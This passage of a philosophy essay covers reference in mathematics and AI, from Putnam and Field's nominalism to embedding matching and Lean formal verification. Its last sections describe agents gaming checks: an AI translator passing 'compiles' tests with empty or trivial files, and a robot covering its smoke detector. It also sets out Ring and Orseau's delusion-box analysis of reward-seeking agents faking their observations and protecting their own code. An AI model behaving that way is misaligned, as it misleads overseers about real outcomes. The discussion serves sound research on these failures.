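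Horsten can reply that he assumes we refer to the standard numbers and asks how we came to do so. Because he is not trying to refute the sceptic, he can use words like "finite" himself. Like the causal theorist, he can add that calculating itself, rather than a sentence about calculating, fixes the reference.

But a causal theorist can point to a cable that someone has laid, whereas nobody has performed infinitely many additions. Every sum that people or machines have worked out correctly is also correct in every non-standard model, because each of these models begins with a copy of the ordinary numbers. Actual use therefore does not exclude the non-standard models. Use may exclude them if it includes what we could do in principle, but then Thoralf can ask his question again.

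Thoralf's own argument has a problem, because he has to use model theory to show that Peano arithmetic has many models, and he assumes that the words of model theory have definite meanings. Button and Smith think he does better to challenge the realist to explain, by her own standards, how people can refer to abstract objects at all. They doubt that more mathematics will answer that challenge.

Another common proposal is to use second-order logic, whose induction axiom covers every set of numbers and so excludes the non-standard models. Halbach and Horsten object that this relies on the notion of all sets of numbers, which they find more problematic than the notion of a number. Tim Button and Sean Walsh have since developed an "internalist" version of the proposal. In *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, Picollo and Waxman accept that this version arguably explains how we pick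 out unique structures, but they do not accept that this is enough to give mathematical language determinate content.

### Newman's objection

Structuralists about arithmetic think it needs only objects arranged in the right structure, whatever those objects are. Bertrand Russell took a similar view of the physical world in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he argued that we can know the structure of the causes of our experiences but very little about what these causes are like in themselves. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about the physical world.

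A theory might claim only that some relation connects three things in a chain, the first to the second and the second to the third. Any three objects, such as a boiler, a shoe and a star, satisfy this theory, because the pairs "boiler and shoe" and "shoe and star" make up such a relation even if the objects have nothing to do with one another. The theory is therefore true as long as the world contains at least three things. In general, if any set of pairs counts as a relation, a claim about structure alone establishes little more than how many things there are. Russell accepted this objection in a letter to Newman.

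To say more, a theory has to specify which relation it is about, such as "feeds" or "is hotter than". But the theory then depends on what "feeds" refers to, which is Putnam's question again. One can also follow Lewis and allow only natural relations.

### Matching words with pictures

Researchers can use neural networks to test how far structure can settle what a symbol refers to when the relation is fixed. Many networks turn a text or an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space. Training usually puts similar items close together. The numbers in one network's embeddings don't correspond in any fixed way to those in another's, but one can compare the distances between points in one space with those in the other.

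For example, suppose an image network places three unlabelled groups of pictures, X, Y and Z, so that X and Y are 2 apart, X and Z are 7 apart, and Y and Z are 8 apart. A language network places "cat" and "dog" 3 apart, "cat" and "airplane" 7 apart, and "dog" and "airplane" 9 apart. If X is "cat", Y is "dog" and Z is "airplane", the squared differences between the distances add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Swapping "cat" and "dog" gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the other four pairings fit much worse. So one can guess that X contains the cats without having seen a labelled picture. The method would fail if cats and dogs were equally far from airplanes, because the swap would then fit just as well.

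Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. Their smaller tests used ten kinds of thing and ten words, which can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. They averaged the image embeddings for each kind and the text embeddings for each word, then searched for the pairing that best matched the distances between kinds to the distances between words. A random pairing gets 10% right on average, and most models did better. The best results came from DINOv2, which had learned from images without captions or labels and got 80% right on one set of images and 100% on another.

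Larger tests worked for some groups of up to about 40 kinds, but Schnaus and colleagues had chosen these groups because the distances among their images closely matched the distances among their words, which can only be checked by someone who knows the correct pairing. Even in the smaller tests, they used labels to sort the images into kinds before averaging them. When a program sorted the images instead, the best system classified 51.1% of them correctly, well above chance but far below what ordinary training with labels achieves.

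Schnaus and colleagues doubt that the method could match abstract expressions such as "freedom of speech", which have no clear counterpart in images. They also report that shuffling the correct pairs makes the fit worse even for untrained networks with random settings. Some of the shared structure may therefore come from the images and texts themselves rather than from what the networks learned about the world.

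### Translating between text embeddings

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked with text alone but matched individual passages instead of averages. They gave their system, vec2vec, one million embeddings from each of two text models. The two sets came from different passages, so no passage appeared in both. The system learned to translate between the two spaces by meeting three main requirements:

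- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between embeddings.

To test it, they translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 embeddings in the other space (800 for tweets) belonged to the same passage. The table shows how often it did for four pairs of models.

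| Translation | Passages like those in training | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is less impressive because Stella and GTE are built on the same underlying model, and their embeddings of the ordinary passages matched perfectly without any translation. For the other three pairs, untranslated embeddings almost never matched. Even the 1% result for medical records is far better than chance, but it would be useless for identifying a patient's record.

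Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Accuracy on one pair of models fell from 92% to 1% when they used 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million. Results were mostly poor for CLIP, a model trained partly on images, with accuracy between 0% and 72%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has since used simpler, linear transformations for the same task.

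These experiments do not refute Newman, because the researchers chose which relation to compare. They compared distances, which training had made reflect similarity in both networks. Given that relation, though, structure can carry a surprising amount of information about which items correspond.

The experiments also show how someone could find a correspondence, but not what makes it correct. Schnaus and colleagues could count correct pairs only because people had already used words like "cat" for certain pictures. Jha and colleagues matched text embeddings with other text embeddings. Someone with two Chinese dictionaries might match their entries in much the same way without knowing what any of the words mean.

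### Measuring instead of asking

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a practical test. In a given set of environments, a variable inside an agent is a symbol for some feature of the world if knowing the variable lets one predict the feature well. One can measure this by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the variable reduces uncertainty about the feature.

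Suppose boiler 2 is too hot half the time, so that an engineer who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty. If the program makes both kinds of error equally often, the mutual information between "Hb" and the boiler's condition is as follows:

| How often the program is right | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| always | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits |
| never | 1 bit |

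The set of environments matters because variables that agree in one set may differ in another. Armstrong gives the example of a thermostat. In a laboratory, the current in its wire tracks the room's temperature almost perfectly. Outside it, someone may leave the thermostat's thermometer in the sun or replace the wire. The thermostat's variable then still tracks the current but not the temperature, so Armstrong says that "measuring current" describes it better. A person who wanted the correct temperature would move the thermometer into the shade, though a clever enough opponent could fool her too.

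Similarly, if researchers train a network only on black cats and white dogs, its output tracks "cat" and "black" equally well. Armstrong thinks that within this set of pictures, there is no real answer to which of the two the output means. To distinguish them, researchers have to show the network a white cat or a black dog. This makes part of the dispute about reference testable. To find out whether "Hb" tracks the boiler or the wire, an engineer can warm the wire while the boiler is cold.

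Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, asks what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether they are well grounded. He imagines an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered ancient script. With a short bilingual text as a key, one could read all of it. A random text of the same length might also have a "key" that turned it into truths about the world, but that key would have to contain nearly all the information.

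This suggests an answer to Putnam that is easier to apply than Lewis's. One can prefer the interpretation with the shortest description, since a reshuffled interpretation usually has to describe the reshuffling as well. However, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for "whatever comes after a hot thing", the reshuffled interpretation might be shorter.

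The last row of the table shows a more serious limit. A program that is always wrong gets the same score as one that is always right, because an engineer who knows it is always wrong can predict the boiler's condition perfectly. Mutual information stays the same if one swaps the labels "hot" and "cold", so it cannot determine which of them "Hb" stands for. One would have to look at what the program does with "Hb", such as ringing a bell that brings someone to cool the boiler. Success semantics relies on this kind of evidence.

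A reader of Armstrong's post objected that by starting from variables, he had assumed the connection he wanted to explain. The objection is fair if the question is what makes something a symbol, but it matters less to an engineer who already has a variable and wants to know what she can infer from it. She can't apply the test to the numeral "7", however, because the number 7 is the same in every environment, so there is nothing to predict.

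## Can mathematics be useful if its symbols refer to nothing?

No sensor can detect the number 7, and moving a cable can't change what "7" refers to. Some philosophers conclude that the numeral refers to nothing. *Game formalists* hold that arithmetic is a game played with signs, so "2 + 3 = 5" is correct only in the sense that a chess move is legal. If they are right, engineers build bridges using symbols that have no referents.

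### Frege's objection

The best-known discussion of game formalism is Gottlob Frege's attack on it in the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1903). Frege was answering the mathematician Johannes Thomae, who wrote in 1898 that, on the formal view, arithmetic is a game with signs that one may call empty. Frege replied that "applicability alone" raises arithmetic from a game to a science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011) now accepts recent scholarship arguing that Frege misread Thomae, who allowed number words to refer and ignored their referents only while calculating. Frege's objection still applies to anyone who holds that the signs are empty.

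Suppose a builder has 12 crates with 12 bolts in each. She works out that 12 × 12 = 144, and finds 144 bolts when she empties the crates. She used the numerals only to get from a claim about crates to a claim about bolts. Wittgenstein described this pattern in his *Tractatus*, writing that "in real life a mathematical proposition is never what we want". A formalist has to explain why rules for numerals lead from true claims about physical things to other true claims about them, and why the same rules work for bolts, pears and volts.

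She also has to explain why other rules don't work. In arithmetic modulo 4, which starts again from 0 after 3, one can derive 3 + 1 = 0. This game is as well defined as ordinary arithmetic, and it is useful for tracking the position of a valve wheel, which is back where it started after three quarter-turns and then one more. But a plant that has three boilers and buys another has four, not zero. The rules of a game therefore don't determine whether it is useful for counting boilers.

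Frege also objected that the theory of a game differs from the game. A formalist may avoid numbers by talking only about marks on paper. But if she says that nobody can derive "0 = 1" from the rules, she is talking about infinitely many possible derivations, most of which nobody will ever write down. These derivations, like numbers, seem to be abstract objects.

### Turing's bridge

Wittgenstein returned to the subject in lectures at Cambridge in 1939, which Alan Turing attended. Matthíasson (2020) reconstructs their argument in *Contradictions and falling bridges*. Wittgenstein held that people adopt rules of calculation because the rules are useful, and then use them to judge experience. If someone empties 25 boxes of 25 apples and counts 624, we conclude that she miscounted or that an apple got lost, not that 25 × 25 isn't 625. On this view, the symbols in "25 × 25 = 625" need no referents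 because the equation is a rule for describing things like apples.

Wittgenstein also thought that a contradiction in such rules might do no harm. The sentence "I am lying" leads to a contradiction, but people don't draw any conclusions from it. Turing replied that if clerks used a contradictory system to design a bridge, the bridge might fall. Wittgenstein said that bridges fall because engineers have the wrong natural law or someone has multiplied wrongly. He denied that a bridge could fall because "the calculus is wrong", but the philosopher Charles Chihara later argued that it could.

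| What is wrong | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | A clerk writes 12 × 13 = 144 | Repeat the calculation |
| The calculus | The rules yield both 12 × 12 = 144 and 12 × 12 ≠ 144 | Study the rules |
| The physical theory | A formula overstates what a cable can carry | Test some cables |

A hidden contradiction can let someone derive an unrelated claim through ordinary steps. From "12 × 12 = 144", a clerk may derive "12 × 12 = 144 or this cable can carry 500 tonnes". Many pages later, he combines this with "12 × 12 ≠ 144" and derives that the cable can carry 500 tonnes, without ever using a rule that says "from a contradiction, derive anything". To block the derivation, one has to change the rules for words like "or", as logicians do in *paraconsistent* logics.

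Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein on the assumption that the engineers have adopted such a logic. A clerk who draws a conclusion from a contradiction has then broken a rule, and his colleagues will find the mistake when they check his work. If the system also yields a false statement about forces, Matthíasson counts this as a wrong description of nature, like any other. (*Not a difference of opinion* (2024) argues that Wittgenstein never meant to deny that such disasters would occur.)

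But Turing's clerks had not adopted a special logic. They followed the rules they had, so nobody would find a mistake in their work, and testing more cables would not show which rule to repair. Chihara's extra possibility is therefore worth keeping. Wittgenstein was right, though, that contradictions are not the only danger in a calculus. Arithmetic modulo 4 is consistent, but an engineer who used it to count cables would get the wrong total whenever there were four or more.

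### Field's answer

In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field proposed a property that distinguishes good mathematics from these bad systems. Field takes reference in mathematics literally, so he thinks "7 is prime" could be true only if the number 7 existed. Since he believes there are no numbers, he considers the sentence false, along with most of standard mathematics. He then has to explain why a false theory is so useful.

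Call a claim *nominalistic* if it is about physical things and does not mention numbers, sets or other mathematical objects. A mathematical theory S is *conservative* if, for every set N of nominalistic claims and every nominalistic claim A,

if N + S ⊨ A, then N ⊨ A.

A mathematical theory S is conservative if adding it to a nominalistic theory N, which makes claims only about physical things, never yields a claim about physical things that did not already follow from N. So if N is true and S is conservative, any nominalistic conclusion that follows from both is true, even if S is false. Belnap's test for "tonk" was similar but concerned what one can derive.

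A contradictory theory fails the test of conservativeness because everything follows from it, but a consistent theory can fail too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Nominalism* quotes Field's example of discovering that standard mathematics implies that the Paris Commune was defeated. The Commune was defeated, but Field thought nearly everyone would still want to revise the mathematics, since it should not settle such matters. Physical theories, by contrast, are supposed to tell us something new about the world, so nobody should expect them to be conservative.

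### Two apples and three pears

A bowl contains exactly two apples and three pears, and no other fruit. With numbers, one can derive how many fruits it contains as follows:

1. The number of apples is 2, and the number of pears is 3.
2. Nothing is both an apple and a pear.
3. If nothing is both F and G, the number of things that are F or G is the number of Fs plus the number of Gs.
4. 2 + 3 = 5.
5. So the number of fruits is 5.

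Logicians can express "there are exactly two apples" without a numeral:

∃x∃y(Ax ∧ Ay ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Az → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

This means that some x and y are apples, that they are different, and that every apple is one of them. "Exactly three pears" and "exactly five fruits" work the same way with more variables. The derivation then needs no arithmetic:

1. Call the apples a and b, and the pears c, d and e.
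2. The apples differ from each other, and so do the pears, because that is part of what "exactly two" and "exactly three" mean here.
3. Each apple differs from each pear, because nothing is both.
4. So a, b, c, d and e are all different.
5. Every fruit in the bowl is an apple or a pear, so it is one of these five.

This is "there are exactly five fruits" written without numerals. The conclusion reached with numbers already followed from the facts about the apples and pears. With arithmetic modulo 4, line 4 of the derivation with numbers would be 2 + 3 = 1, and the conclusion would be that the bowl contains exactly one fruit. That does not follow from the facts about the bowl, so this arithmetic is not conservative when used to count fruit.

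The derivation without numbers is longer because it has to distinguish every fruit from every other. Five fruits form ten pairs, while 20 apples and 30 pears form 1,225. With numbers, 20 + 30 is still a single sum. *Platonism, De Re, and (Philosophy of) Mathematical Practice* (2023) likewise suggests that we can compare small collections without numbers but would probably need them for much bigger ones. Field can accept this because he says only that we could do without numbers in principle.

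### Physics without numbers

Physics needs much more than counting. Saying that a beam is 3 metres long relates the beam to a number, and Field has to replace that relation with relations among physical things. He uses "y is between x and z" and "x is as far from y as z is from w", for example.

Suppose four bolts, a, b, c and d, are equally spaced in that order along a straight beam. An engineer can label them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since 2 − 0 = 3 − 1, she concludes that a is as far from c as b is from d. She could also have used the labels 5, 7, 9 and 11, because the inference requires only that equal differences stand for equal distances. Or she could have reached the same conclusion without numbers, from the geometrical axiom that adding equal distances gives equal distances.

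Field did this on a large scale for Newton's theory of gravitation. He wrote a theory that uses only comparisons to describe points of space-time and their mass and gravitational properties. He then proved *representation theorems*, which show that one can label the points with numbers so that relations among the numbers match relations among the points. A physicist can therefore translate a physical claim into numbers, calculate, and translate the result back. This also explains why the choice between metres and feet makes no difference.

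Field's method requires belief in infinitely many points and regions of space-time, which he considers physical. It is also hard to extend. David Malament objected in 1982 that some theories describe the possible states of a system, and that possible states are no more physical than numbers. Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr worked on extending the method to general relativity in 2012. *The Intrinsic Structure of Quantum Mechanics* (2018), which applies it to quantum theory, describes Field's own success as partial.

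Joseph Melia objects that Field proved a certain set theory conservative but did not show that all useful applied mathematics fits into it. Answering him would require knowing how much mathematics scientists use. *From foundations to applications* (2026) suggests that *reverse mathematics*, which determines the axioms a given theorem needs, could help, but says that much detailed work remains. So Field has explained in detail why mathematics works in one major theory, and it is reasonable to hope that similar explanations can be given for others.

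### Shapiro's objection

Stewart Shapiro argued in 1983 that Field's claim has two different meanings, since it can be about logical consequence or about derivability. Consequence and derivability are equivalent in first-order logic. But Field's original theory was second-order because it generalised over all regions of space-time, and no set of rules can derive every consequence in second-order logic.

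Ketland (1999), in *Geometry, arithmetic and nominalism*, outlines how an argument from Gödel applies to such a physical theory N:

1. N describes lines that contain an endless row of evenly spaced points. These can play the part of 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Gödel showed how to code statements about derivations as statements about numbers. So some sentence about the points, Con(N), is true of the row exactly if nobody can derive a contradiction from N.
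3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, one cannot derive Con(N) from N, if N is consistent.
4. One can derive it with the help of set theory, by proving that N has a model.

So set theory makes it possible to derive a new sentence about points of space-time. This makes set theory non-conservative in terms of derivations, but it is still conservative in terms of models. In second-order logic, the row has the same arrangement as the ordinary numbers in every model of N. Con(N) is therefore true in all of them and is a consequence of N, although it cannot be derived by N's own rules.

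David Hilbert had met a similar obstacle. He wanted to show, by elementary means, that any elementary conclusion reached by reasoning about infinite sets could also be reached without them. Most logicians think Gödel's theorem ruled this out. *A Conservation Theorem for Mereology* (2012) compares the two programmes.

Field can avoid the problem by using a first-order theory with an axiom that provides a region for any group of points that a formula describes. In *conservative extensions of nominalistic theories*, Field (2000) explains that the extension is conservative if these formulas contain no vocabulary from set theory. He admits that the representation theorems are then slightly weaker, but considers them adequate for all practical purposes.

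Ketland (2000), in a reply with the same title, accepts the technical point but thinks the restriction begs the question. Realists about sets want to use them to describe more regions, as the ordinary mathematical theory of space-time does. Unlike Field's replacement, that theory still yields Con(N). Ketland calls it an open problem whether any of the missing theorems matter to physics.

Engineers don't need Con(N) to build bridges, so the objection does little to weaken Field's explanation of why they can trust mathematics. It does more to weaken the idea that mathematics only saves time. If Field keeps the second-order theory, mathematics lets us derive some physical conclusions that we couldn't derive from N alone.

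### Consequence without models

To call Con(N) a consequence of N, Field needs a notion of consequence that goes beyond derivation. The obvious choice is Tarski's definition, which refers to models, and models are sets. If there are no sets, no model can make the premises of an argument true and its conclusion false, so every conclusion would follow from any premises. The teaching notes *Field on Nominalism* add that this problem is especially awkward for Field, because he explains accepting a mathematical claim as believing that it follows from standard mathematics, and would therefore have to accept "2 + 2 = 5" too.

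Field replies that Tarski's definition is not literally true. He takes consequence to be a primitive notion, which we learn through rules for its use and cannot define. Roughly, A follows from N if it is impossible for N to be true and A false. Mary Leng defends this order of explanation with the example of the set of all sets. It seems more natural to say that there is no such set because there couldn't be one than the reverse.

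Wright and Bob Hale argue in *Nominalism and the contingency of abstract objects* (1992) that if a consistent theory is one that could have been true, and set theory is consistent, then sets could have existed. Field thinks they don't exist, but it is hard to say what would have had to be different for them to exist.

Field's proof of conservativeness raises a related difficulty because it uses set theory. It starts with a domain in which N is true and adds sets built from the members of this domain, so that N and set theory are true together. A believer in sets can hardly object to this, but Field, who does not believe in sets, needs another reason to trust the result. He later published *A nominalistic proof of the conservativeness of set theory* (1992) to provide one.

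So Field's argument depends on the notion of consequence, but he doesn't need model theory to define it. He can use models as he uses numbers, as a convenient way to find out what follows from what. In that case, though, he has to accept facts about possibility without explaining them.

### Why boilers are different

Field's argument supports the view that mathematical words can be useful without referring to anything, provided that physical words such as "apple" do refer. His explanation starts with claims about apples and pears that are true because of what is in the bowl. Conservativeness guarantees that reasoning with numbers won't lead from these truths to a falsehood about the fruit, but it can't make the original claims true.

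H at the power plant cannot be treated as Field treats "7" if only sensor readings and bells count as physical. The program and its wiring amount to three rules: if the sensor on boiler 2 passes the limit, then Hb; everything that is H is A; and if Ab, the bell rings. Together they imply that the bell rings if the sensor passes the limit, which is why the plant bought the program. This implied sentence contains neither H nor A, but it does not follow from logic alone, so the rules are not conservative.

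An engineer could write that sentence directly and delete H. The system would still ring the same bell, but she could no longer state in it that the sensor is wrong and boiler 2 is cold.

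## What a formally correct system can still get wrong about the world

A proof that the boiler program is correct would not reveal a broken sensor. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that every such proof has this limit. He opened the paper with a false alarm that could have led to a nuclear war.

### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the system's designers had not expected. The people who assessed the report had good reasons to doubt it, since the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They still needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false, according to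 *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*.

Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would not have helped. Such a proof shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy its *specification*, a formal description of what the program should do. But the programmers base both the program and the specification on the same simplified picture of the world. If this picture leaves out the moon, the program can satisfy its specification and still report the moon as missiles.

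Smith called the picture a "model", though logicians would call it a structure. Model theory does not explain how such a structure relates to the world, and Smith thought that nobody had a theory of that relation. He wanted computer scientists to call their "proofs of correctness" proofs of "relative consistency", since they show only that two formal descriptions are compatible.

A specification can also fail to express what its author wanted. In Smith's example, a programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. She then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version, which also meets its specification, returns −1 and −14. The programmer knew what she wanted but failed to write it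 down, whereas the designers at Thule may have written down everything they thought of.

### What a proof checker verifies

Smith expected fewer difficulties in mathematics, because its subject matter already consists of abstract structures. Mathematicians now often write theorems and proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows the rules and that the proof ends with the stated theorem.

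*Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it, it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and it does not depend on "sorry", a command that lets an author leave a gap. Other programs, such as Comparator, guard against tricks that satisfy the kernel by changing the surrounding definitions.

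Such checks are valuable because AI systems now produce many plausible but bad proofs. Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) used an AI system and human experts to examine 700 supposedly open conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". By contrast, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI benchmark based on Erdős's questions, treats a proof that Lean accepts as "definitive rather than evidence".

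Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so someone has to check that this statement matches the intended one. Suppose a storekeeper wants to prove that she will never run out of valves, and she formalizes this as the claim that deliveries minus withdrawals is always at least 0. If she has declared both quantities as natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The kernel will accept a very short proof, which is correct but gives her no information about the valves.

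### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's AI system Aristotle to prove a Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right.

The problem starts with a set of whole numbers, called bases, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power used at most once. In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers of each base start with d⁰, which is 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are therefore 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. This version has a short proof:

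1. Suppose the terms so far can produce every number up to their total, S. If the next term x is at most S + 1, adding it produces every number up to S + x. So no gaps appear as long as each term is at most one more than the total of those before it.
2. For each base d, the powers that come before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so S is at least x − 1.
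4. Each term is therefore small enough, and every number is a sum of the required kind.

In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, in which the powers may have to start higher. If they start at 3, 4 and 7, the argument fails immediately because the first term, 3, is more than one above the previous total of 0.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, explained in the discussion that Erdős had asked the easier question in two obscure collections in 1997. Aristotle's proof is correct for that question but apparently does not help with the harder one. Bloom thought that Erdős might have meant the harder problem and written it down wrongly, but called this "pure speculation".

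Accounts of what went wrong differ. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the case as a wrong formalisation that nobody noticed until the AI system found a trivial proof. The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The more important discrepancy was already in the English texts, so a careful translator working only from the 1997 version could have reproduced it.

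Problem 480 is a clearer case of bad translation. It concerns how close together two terms of a sequence must come when they are n places apart. The Lean statement should have required n to be nonzero, but it put that requirement on another variable, m. This allowed n to be 0, in which case the two terms are the same term and the distance between them is 0.

### How often the statement is wrong

Several recent studies have measured how often a Lean statement differs from the intended one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 published theorems, which people formalised and reviewed by hand before AI systems looked for errors. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested how well an AI agent translated statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted how many translations compiled, meaning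 Lean accepted them as well-formed. Three reviewers then read those that two AI judges had rejected. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time.

| Study | What people or AI systems checked | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 statements in a published test set | at least 14 |
| *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* | 50 theorems that people had already reviewed | 11 |
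| Zhang and colleagues | 198 translations that compiled | at least 54 |
| *LeanSide* | 1,038 correct steps by students | 18 |
| *LeanSide* | 117 incorrect steps by students | 22 |

These rates are not directly comparable. Many of the errors also would not lead anyone to claim a false success. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in *Formal Conjectures*, only three made the problem weaker than intended. Four were impossible to prove, and the other seven were at least as hard as the original problems.

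Feedback from Lean can also make a translation less faithful. Zhang and colleagues found that this feedback accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of this increase came from translations that failed the test of meaning. In LeanSide, a student's incorrect step sometimes did not compile, so the system revised it until it did, which corrected the student's mistake. This helps explain why the system handled incorrect steps so much worse than correct ones.

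Newer AI systems seem to translate much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations of the textbook statements, 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's, and 21% of its own first attempts. A further review classified only 4 of the newer systems' 54 rejected translations as real errors, though Opus 5.5 did part of this review. Mistranslations may therefore become rarer, but the kernel still can't detect those that remain.

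### A clear reading or no fire

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes developers who used "compiles without errors" as the test of success for an automatic translator. In the first run, all five files it produced were empty, and an empty file compiles. The developers then required each file to contain a definition, but a file that defined "congruent number" as `True` could still pass. After they excluded such definitions, one file contained a correct definition but no theorem.

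The developers wanted faithful translations but tested for a signal that usually accompanies them. An agent's goal can have the same fault. For Kowalski, a sentence is true if it matches the agent's inputs, wherever those come from. If a fire-fighting robot's goal is for "the kitchen is clear" to match its inputs, covering the smoke detector meets the goal as well as putting out the fire does.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this problem a formal version in 2011. They divided an agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a *delusion box*, through which every observation has to pass. At each step t, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box. If the inner environment sends the observation e, the agent receives

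o = d(e).

At first, the box leaves observations unchanged. But the agent can program it to output "clear" whatever is happening in the kitchen. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would do this.

Consider an agent that tries to maximise a reward between 0 and 1, which is part of each observation. Let P be how probable the agent considers it that the box exists, and let r be its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. By using the box, it can expect at least P per step. By not using it, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P), even if it would get the maximum reward whenever there was no box. The agent therefore uses the box as soon as

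P > 1/(2 − r),

if not earlier. A robot that earned an average of 0.75 by fighting fires would use the box by the time it was 80% sure that the box existed.

Two other kinds of agent also use the box. One seeks a certain series of observations, which the box can supply sooner than the world does. The other tries to predict its next observation, and the box can make every observation easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But it might let a fire burn to see what happened, so it would be a poor firefighter.

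Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Such a robot might still watch the house closely, but only for threats to itself. These results are about idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and most have supporting arguments rather than complete proofs.

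### Keeping the same goal under a new theory

A designer could try to fix this by giving the robot a goal about fires instead of readings. Readings keep the same form when an agent adopts a new theory of the world, but a goal about things may no longer make sense. For example, an agent might want to keep the atoms in a room moving at a certain average speed and then adopt quantum theory, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*. He still preferred goals about the world, because a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

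De Blanc proposed translating the goal by matching each state in the new theory with one or more states in the old one. The best match is the one for which the two theories, translated into each other, give the most similar predictions about how actions change the state and what the agent will observe. A new state is then as desirable as the old state or states that match it.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in cell 4, at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. His program found the match in the first two columns of the table. The last two columns show how desirable each new cell becomes if the original goal was cell 4 or, as a further example, cell 3.

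| New cell | Matching old cell | Goal: old cell 4 | Goal: old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent whose goal was to be at the right end still goes there, as most people would expect. If its goal was to be in cell 3, it now goes to new cell 4. This is correct if the designer chose cell 3 because it was next to the right end, but wrong if she chose it because it was two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old theory, so comparing the two theories cannot show which she meant. De Blanc called his own method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large theories.

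### Goals over an environment model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent should first learn an *environment model*, a description of its surroundings and how they change, and then judge outcomes by the state of the environment according to this model. He gave his dogs as an example. He could not see or hear them as he wrote, but he was satisfied because he believed they were resting in the kitchen.

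One of Hibbard's formal examples amounts to an agent and three switches that turn on and off in a pattern. The agent can see two of the switches, and succeeds whenever it sets a switch of its own to match the third. It can also overwrite its two readings, an ability that acts as a simple delusion box. The pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so if the agent overwrote its readings, it would gradually lose track of the third switch and do little better than guessing. Hibbard proved that the agent does not overwrite them. The fire-fighting robot would similarly gain nothing by covering the detector, because its environment model would include both the cover and the fire.

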